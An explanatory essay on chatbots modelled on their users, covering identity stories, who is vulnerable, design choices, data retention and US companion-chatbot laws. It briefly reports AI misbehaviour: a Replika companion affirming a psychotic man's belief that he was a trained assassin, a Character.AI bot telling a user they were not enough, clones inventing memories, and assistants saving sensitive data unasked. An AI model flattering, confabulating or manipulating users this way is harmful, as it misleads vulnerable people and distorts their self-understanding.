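Trait ratings capture only part of a person's identity, which also includes the stories they tell about who they are, how they got there and where they are going. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) describes how a chatbot could either help with these stories or spoil them.

Osler starts from the idea that people rarely compose such stories alone. When someone tells a friend about a hard day at work, the friend's questions and reactions shape how she understands it. A chatbot can do some of this. If it tells her she was brave to raise a difficult subject, it offers an interpretation, which a diary can't do. This may be especially valuable to people who are lonely or ashamed of something, because they may have nobody else to tell. The philosopher Anna Bortolan argues that digital records can also support a person's sense of who she is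 during depression, when she may lose sight of it. For example, a mood tracker might remind her that earlier episodes passed.

One of Osler's objections is that the chatbot may have too much authority. The philosopher Eleanor Byrne uses the term "narrative deference" for letting somebody else take charge of how an important part of one's life is told. Osler thinks chatbots invite this because people respond to them as companions but also trust them as impartial machines. But chatbots learn from text full of social prejudice, and may nudge people from marginalised groups towards more conventional stories about themselves.

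A second concern is that the user may have too much control. Osler's sister would accept a story in which Osler was bossy but question one in which she was quiet. A chatbot that tends to agree would probably accept either. By choosing what to disclose and how to phrase it, a user can get what looks like a second opinion but is really her own. Osler's extreme example is a man, later diagnosed with psychosis, who was arrested in 2021 over a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika companion assured him of his abilities.

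The sister has known Osler for years and has her own evidence of what Osler is like. A self-clone has even less independent evidence than most chatbots, because its makers build it from what the user has supplied. It can remind the user of something she wrote and has forgotten, or show her a pattern in her writing. But it has no evidence that her colleagues find her impatient unless she mentions it.

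However, a flattering story is not always false. Osler doubts that a fully accurate account of oneself is possible, or even desirable. Someone who starts to think of herself as a person who speaks up may begin to do so, which makes the story true. The man who hoped to learn from his social media clone had something like this in mind. The main concern is whether events and other people can still correct the story. A user who practises speaking up with a chatbot will soon find out how well the description fits if she then tries it at work, but she may never find out if she talks only to the chatbot.

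The evidence suggests that people resist some of this influence. Participants in *Rewriting the Self* noticed at once when the AI's story was not theirs, and changed it. But they could compare a finished text with their own. When a story develops over months of friendly conversation, people have no original to compare it with. Researchers could test Osler's worry by comparing people's descriptions of themselves with their friends' descriptions of them, before and after several months with a chatbot. If the self-descriptions moved away from the friends' descriptions, the chatbot would have made people's stories less accurate, or at least less shared.

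### Who may be more vulnerable

In their paper on the self-clone experiment, Shirvani and colleagues suggest that the risks to identity may be greater for people with lower cognitive or emotional capacities and for adolescents, who are still working out who they are and may struggle to separate themselves from a clone's influence. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither is an experimental finding. The experiment by Li and colleagues admitted nobody under 21, and the participants in *Rewriting the Self* and the social media study were all adults. Adolescents might be easier to influence than these participants, or they might treat a clone as a toy and soon lose interest.

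Slightly more evidence exists for people who think badly of themselves, though most of it is anecdotal, like the comments from self-clone users who could not believe in a clone kinder than they were. In one Character.AI role-play, the chatbot played a partner who had cheated on the user and was supposed to make amends. Instead, it told the user that they had not been enough. The user began to cry and recognised their own low self-esteem in the reaction. A cruel chatbot can evidently hurt such people, but a handful of comments can't show that they are at greater risk than anyone else.

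The experiment by Li and colleagues offers indirect evidence on this. People who started out further from the AI's personality did not shift reliably more or less than those who started closer. People with low self-regard probably describe themselves very differently from a cheerful chatbot. If so, the result gives no sign that they are easier to influence. But the study did not measure self-esteem, and 92 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

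People may also be drawn to an AI that shares their difficulties. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports an experiment in which 100 people talked to two versions of a language model, one that imitated anxious language and one that did not. Those with anxiety felt more connected to one version, apparently the anxious one. A self-clone of an anxious person would sound anxious by design. Its user might feel understood, or the clone might repeat her worries in a voice she trusts. Measuring her anxiety after a few weeks, as well as how close she feels to the clone, would help distinguish these outcomes.

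## How should conversational AI that resembles its user be designed?

On current evidence, the most defensible design for an AI version of the user is a short text chat that presents several possible futures, labels them as invented and keeps little data afterwards. Much of the advice behind this design is expert judgement, because experiments have tested only a few of the choices a designer has to make. New US laws will decide some of the untested choices for services that minors can use.

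### What people can use now

Future You is open to the public and, according to its project page, has more than 60,000 users in 190 countries. Its makers describe the chatbot there as a mirror rather than a counsellor. That description fits poorly with the prompt template from the trial, in which the character offered "definitive advice". They also warn that the chatbot can't predict specific details of anyone's life, and they advise users who don't recognise themselves in the character to write more in the opening survey.

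Personal clone services often build copies for other people to talk to. Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words* advertises a clone that relatives or colleagues can question, made from a customer's letters, journals, CV and photos, or from an interview with the company's AI. The service has only 66 clones so far. Shirvani and colleagues mention two others, personal.ai and fraia.ai, that offer clones to do some tasks in their owners' place.

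Shirvani and colleagues note that some people have used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI to build versions of themselves or of people they love, although that is not the apps' main purpose. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude aren't presented as versions of the user, but their memories of earlier conversations may hold much of the information needed to build a self-clone.

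### A framework made from interviews

The most detailed design advice comes from the 2026 framework by Shirvani and colleagues. It is based on hour-long interviews with 16 mental health experts and six prospective users, who discussed slides and hypothetical scenarios. The experts had an average of nine years of clinical experience, but only one had done research related to AI.

The team sorted the experts' remarks into more than 160 codes, merged these into 27 categories and compared them with earlier research to build a framework with three parts. One part covers who the clone is for and which type of therapy it draws on, and another covers safety and ethics. The central part covers five design choices: the clone's persona, how closely it copies the user, how the clone and user relate, how the clone changes over time and how much a clinician is involved. The framework is meant for text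 chatbots used by people with mild difficulties, not for treating illness.

The prospective users rarely added anything new, which the team took as a sign that its themes were robust. This is weak evidence, because the six users averaged 22 years old and the team mostly sorted their comments into categories it had already built from the experts' interviews.

### How close a copy, and of which self?

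A closer copy of the user should be easier to believe in, but it requires more personal data and also copies the user's faults. One clinician warned that a perfect clone would reproduce a client's insecurities, fears and judgements. Shirvani and colleagues therefore recommend copying traits selectively. They add that a perfect copy isn't possible anyway, because people misremember their past selves and hold things back.

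Some mismatches come from the language model. A clone of someone's childhood self might speak fluent English when the child spoke another language, or sound relentlessly cheerful to a depressed user. The framework suggests working such gaps into the story, for example by explaining a future self's optimism as the result of healing. This may keep the conversation going, but if personal growth can explain any difference, the user has no way to tell an insight from an error.

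Designers have more reason for restraint when copying a user's face or voice. Text, voice and an animated face produced similar results in the trial by Albrecht and colleagues, so a designer who clones the user's voice collects a sensitive recording for no demonstrated benefit.

The designer also has to choose which self to copy. A clone can mirror the user as she is now, or play a past, future or improved version of her. It can also speak for one part of her, such as her inner critic, which the experts thought would suit Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts with their own voices. The artist Michelle Huang simulated her younger self by giving GPT-3 her childhood diaries, and reported unexpected emotional healing. Several prospective users wanted a self they could aspire to, and one asked for "a person that I want to become". Such a self can motivate people,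 as the exercise videos seem to have done, but it can also feel out of reach.

For decisions, *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* recommends showing several future selves by default, on the grounds that this increases engagement with the decision "without producing directional bias". The experiment can't rule out a bias, because only 13 people in the group that met both of their future selves changed their choice, eight towards option A and five towards option B. Showing both paths is still sensible, because a user who meets only one future self has nothing to compare it with.

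How optimistic the character should be is an open question. The decision study showed participants only good outcomes and did not examine whether future selves create unrealistic expectations. The experts in the self-clone interviews mostly favoured a mixture of support and challenge. They feared that a harsh clone could start a spiral of self-criticism, and that one that only praised the user would offer no fresh perspective. One prospective user wanted a clone that would "hold me accountable". A trial could settle some of this by giving people the same future self with or without setbacks, then measuring their mood and how they prepared for the choice.

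### Who is speaking, and what does it know?

A character that says "I" as the user is more immersive, but it also makes invented events sound like memories. Some experts preferred "we", which could make the clone feel like a companion. Others worried that "we" would confuse users about the boundary between themselves and the clone, and one mentioned "personality splitting". They preferred language that keeps the clone separate, which should also help users step back from their own thoughts. A simple experiment could test these effects by changing only the wording, for example from "I retrained as a teacher" to "in this version, you retrained as a teacher".

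Designers also have to decide how much authority to give the clone. A clone presented as the user's equal may feel comfortable but repeat her existing views, while she may put more trust in advice from one presented as wiser. Presenting the clone as her older self gives it that authority.

Designers can limit that authority by making the character disclose when it lacks information. Ask Me Anything labels every reply as "Known" (taken from what the customer said), "Inferred" (a guess from the customer's views) or "Unknown". Self-clones could use the same labels, which would have helped with the clones that claimed to remember facts they had never received. A future self would need a fourth label, "Invented", for most of its stories. Designers would also have to check that the labels are accurate, because a guess marked "Known" is worse than an unmarked one.

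Constantly labeling the clone as artificial would interrupt the conversation. Shirvani and colleagues suggest explaining that it is artificial at the start and in the settings, then adding a reminder when the user asks about her deep motives or a high-stakes decision. This seems reasonable for everyday emotional support. But in a chat about whether to go to medical school, almost every question is high-stakes, so reminders would still interrupt often. The decision study proposes a simpler notice: "This is one possible future, not a prediction." It did not test whether the notice changes how much people rely on the character.

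### Ending the chat and updating the character

A session can end after a set number of messages, when the user has covered a topic, or whenever she chooses. A fixed ending limits overuse but may cut off someone who is upset. The framework recommends planned exits for ordinary conversations as well as emergencies. If the user and her clone keep returning to the same complaint, the software should interrupt and encourage her to check her assumptions with someone else. Shirvani and colleagues suggest that a clone could also help its user sum up what she has learned and turn to other people, much as therapists prepare clients for the end of treatment.

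Designers also have to decide who can edit the character. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* proposes letting users flag inaccuracies, rewrite the story or ask for a new one. This makes the user the judge of what sounds like her, but lets her delete every unwelcome remark. Designers could let her correct facts freely while keeping a visible record of what she removed.

A long-term clone has to change as its user does. A counsellor pointed out that a client in the tenth session is not the same person as in the first. The clone becomes outdated if it updates too slowly, but updating too quickly may turn a bad week into a change of character. Shirvani and colleagues suggest waiting for repeated patterns before updating the clone. They also warn that people may not notice their own changes and may see an updated clone as inconsistent. Asking the user to approve each proposed change would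 address both problems.

### When should a clinician take part?

A self-clone used without a clinician is cheaper and more private, and the user may feel that the support comes from her own abilities. The experts were fairly comfortable with such use for everyday stress, but they wanted a professional involved for anything deeper, because a clone could bring up traumatic memories before the user was ready.

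A therapist can be involved by reading transcripts occasionally or by guiding the conversation as it happens. Shirvani and colleagues think light supervision may be enough for safety but not for effective treatment. Supervision also changes what the user has agreed to. One expert expected people to speak more openly to a clone because doing so had no consequences, but it can have consequences if a therapist reads the transcript. The user should know who can read her messages before she sends the first one.

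### What the system keeps

Building an AI self requires information that people usually keep private. According to its project page, Future You anonymises survey responses and conversations and collects them for research. Removing a name may not anonymise a life story, because a turning point, a home town and an unusual career could identify someone to anyone who knew her. The story also describes parents, partners and friends, who have not agreed to have their information collected.

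General assistants collect similar material without asking for a life story. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then donated. The data included 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. For 96% of these memories, a search for words such as "remember" and "store" found no explicit request to remember anything in the user's message. The search may have missed requests phrased in other ways.

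About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% (about 144) contained data in its specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The researchers found only 84 explicit requests to save anything, so at least 60 or so sensitive memories seem to have been saved without one. The number is uncertain because GPT-4o did the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

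Fifty-two percent of the memories described the user's mind, mainly her desires and intentions. One recorded a fear of failure "particularly related to making major career decisions". A future-self chatbot with access to that memory could reassure the user about her fear, or exploit it, without having asked her about it.

Dash and colleagues also found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appear in the user's history, including her earlier memories. They describe this as 84% of memories being "directly grounded" in what users said. That overstates the result, because the figure is a share of words, not of memories, and common words will match almost any history. In a more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stated by users directly or in other words, 14% as following logically from what they said, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may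 have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

People should be able to inspect an assistant's memories before anyone uses them to build a self-clone, because some of those memories may be guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless in an assistant that recommends music, but a self-clone might claim a lifelong passion for the band and tell stories about concerts.

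The researchers trained models to rewrite questions so that they reveal less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a general question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of the rewritten questions prevented the software from linking the sensitive information to the user. This could protect people who use ordinary assistants, but it would defeat the purpose of a self-clone, which needs to link such information to its user.

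Shirvani and colleagues recommend encrypted storage on the user's own device where possible, keeping the data that trains a model separate from the system that runs the clone, and an easy way to wipe the clone. Wiping can be hard when several companies hold parts of the clone. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, a Google model aged the participant's photo, ElevenLabs cloned the voice and an Anthropic model wrote the memories and replies. A delete button would have to remove the aged portrait, the voice clone and the life story as well as the original photo and recording, from every company that holds a copy.

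Designers should also ask for separate consent for each of these uses. Someone who agrees to hear her own voice for ten minutes has not agreed to let a company train a model on it, or to let her employer talk to the clone.

### What the law requires of a replica

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force and the other nine as taking effect in 2027. Some of their provisions would considerably affect AI selves, although the laws were not written for them.

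New York's 2025 law, for example, is poorly suited to chatbots that resemble their users. According to the New York State Senate, it requires users to be reminded, at least once a day and in chats that last over three hours, that they are not talking to a human. A half-hour conversation with a future self would not reach the three-hour threshold. The reminder also corrects the wrong mistake, because a user who knows she is talking to software may still believe it can predict how her life will turn out.

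A stricter New York law, signed in October 2026, protects users under 18. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, explains that it can cover general assistants as well as companions, with some exceptions. The law restricts outputs that suggest human emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user or present the system's own opinions. The law firm Fox Rothschild also lists outputs that imply the AI is an authority figure.

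If New York's law covers future-self chatbots, it would rule out most of their usual design for a 17-year-old, because the character recalls its joys, speaks as someone with the closest possible relationship to the user and gives its opinion of her plans. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* describes a further ban on posing as a real or fictional human in ways that could mislead minors. A clear notice that the character is a simulation might satisfy that rule, but the character still couldn't express those emotions or opinions.

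The same law restricts the use of health or personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum: if a child mentions a peanut allergy, the chatbot may not be allowed to use that fact the next day to warn the child about a candy bar. The restriction would also prevent a teenager's self-clone from using, the next day, most of the information that makes it resemble her. Limiting a service to adults does not avoid the law altogether, because operators must treat users as minors until they have established otherwise.

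California's new law is less restrictive about what a character can say. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that most of its requirements begin on 1 July 2027. For children, operators will have to turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default, and assess the risks before releasing a chatbot. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. This could easily include a self-clone with a memory, but might not include a future-self chatbot that a user talks to only once.

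Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices and likenesses against unauthorised use. It gives little guidance on a clone that someone has requested for herself, but laws like it could matter if the company that made the clone later used an aged image of her face in an advertisement.

### A future self for a careers service

Suppose a university careers service wants to offer students a future-self chatbot, and one of them is a third-year biology student choosing between teaching and laboratory research. The table gives one reasonable design and the main basis for each design decision.

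| Choice | Design for the careers service | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Text chat, with no cloned voice or animated face | Small experiment |
| Persona | A teacher, a researcher and one path the student had not listed | Experiment on stated choices, not careers |
| Optimism | A setback in every path, with real pay and employment figures | Theory and expert judgement |
| Pronoun | "In this version, you became a teacher" | Expert judgement, which is divided |
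| Limits of knowledge | Labels on invented details, and no predictions about exams or job offers | Expert judgement |
| Ending | A list of questions to take to a human adviser | Expert judgement |
| Editing | The student can correct her story and generate a new one | Researchers' judgement |
| Afterwards | Deletion within 48 hours unless she saves a copy | Privacy argument |

The case for text is stronger in career planning than in most settings. Albrecht and colleagues recommend it there because their text users talked most about work. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's bill defines an "ephemeral mode" in which the operator permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours.

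Unlike Future You, the service can replace some of the invented details with facts. If it knows what its biology graduates earn and how many leave teaching within five years, the character can use those figures and label them as real. The student could then check those figures, even though the rest of the conversation is fictional.

Sponsors' money could distort the advice. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* describes a hypothetical careers app that creates more vivid future selves for jobs with its partner employers. A student would see her own name and values in the story and might never suspect that it was sponsored. A university that accepts money from a research company should give that company no influence over the prompts, and an outsider should check that the stories of the future researcher and the future teacher are equally warm and detailed.

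According to Eichen and Leong, California's law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use. Careers guidance might count as educational use, but a company that offers the same chatbot to students under its own name might not be exempt. The service should also not offer the future-self chatbot to school pupils at open days, and should check the age of its youngest students, because some start university at 17.

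Before building anything, the service could consider whether students need to talk to an AI version of their future self. It probably knows former biology students who are now teachers and researchers and can answer questions from experience. It could randomly assign some students to be offered a conversation with a graduate and others one with an AI future self, then compare what each group has done about its plans six months later.
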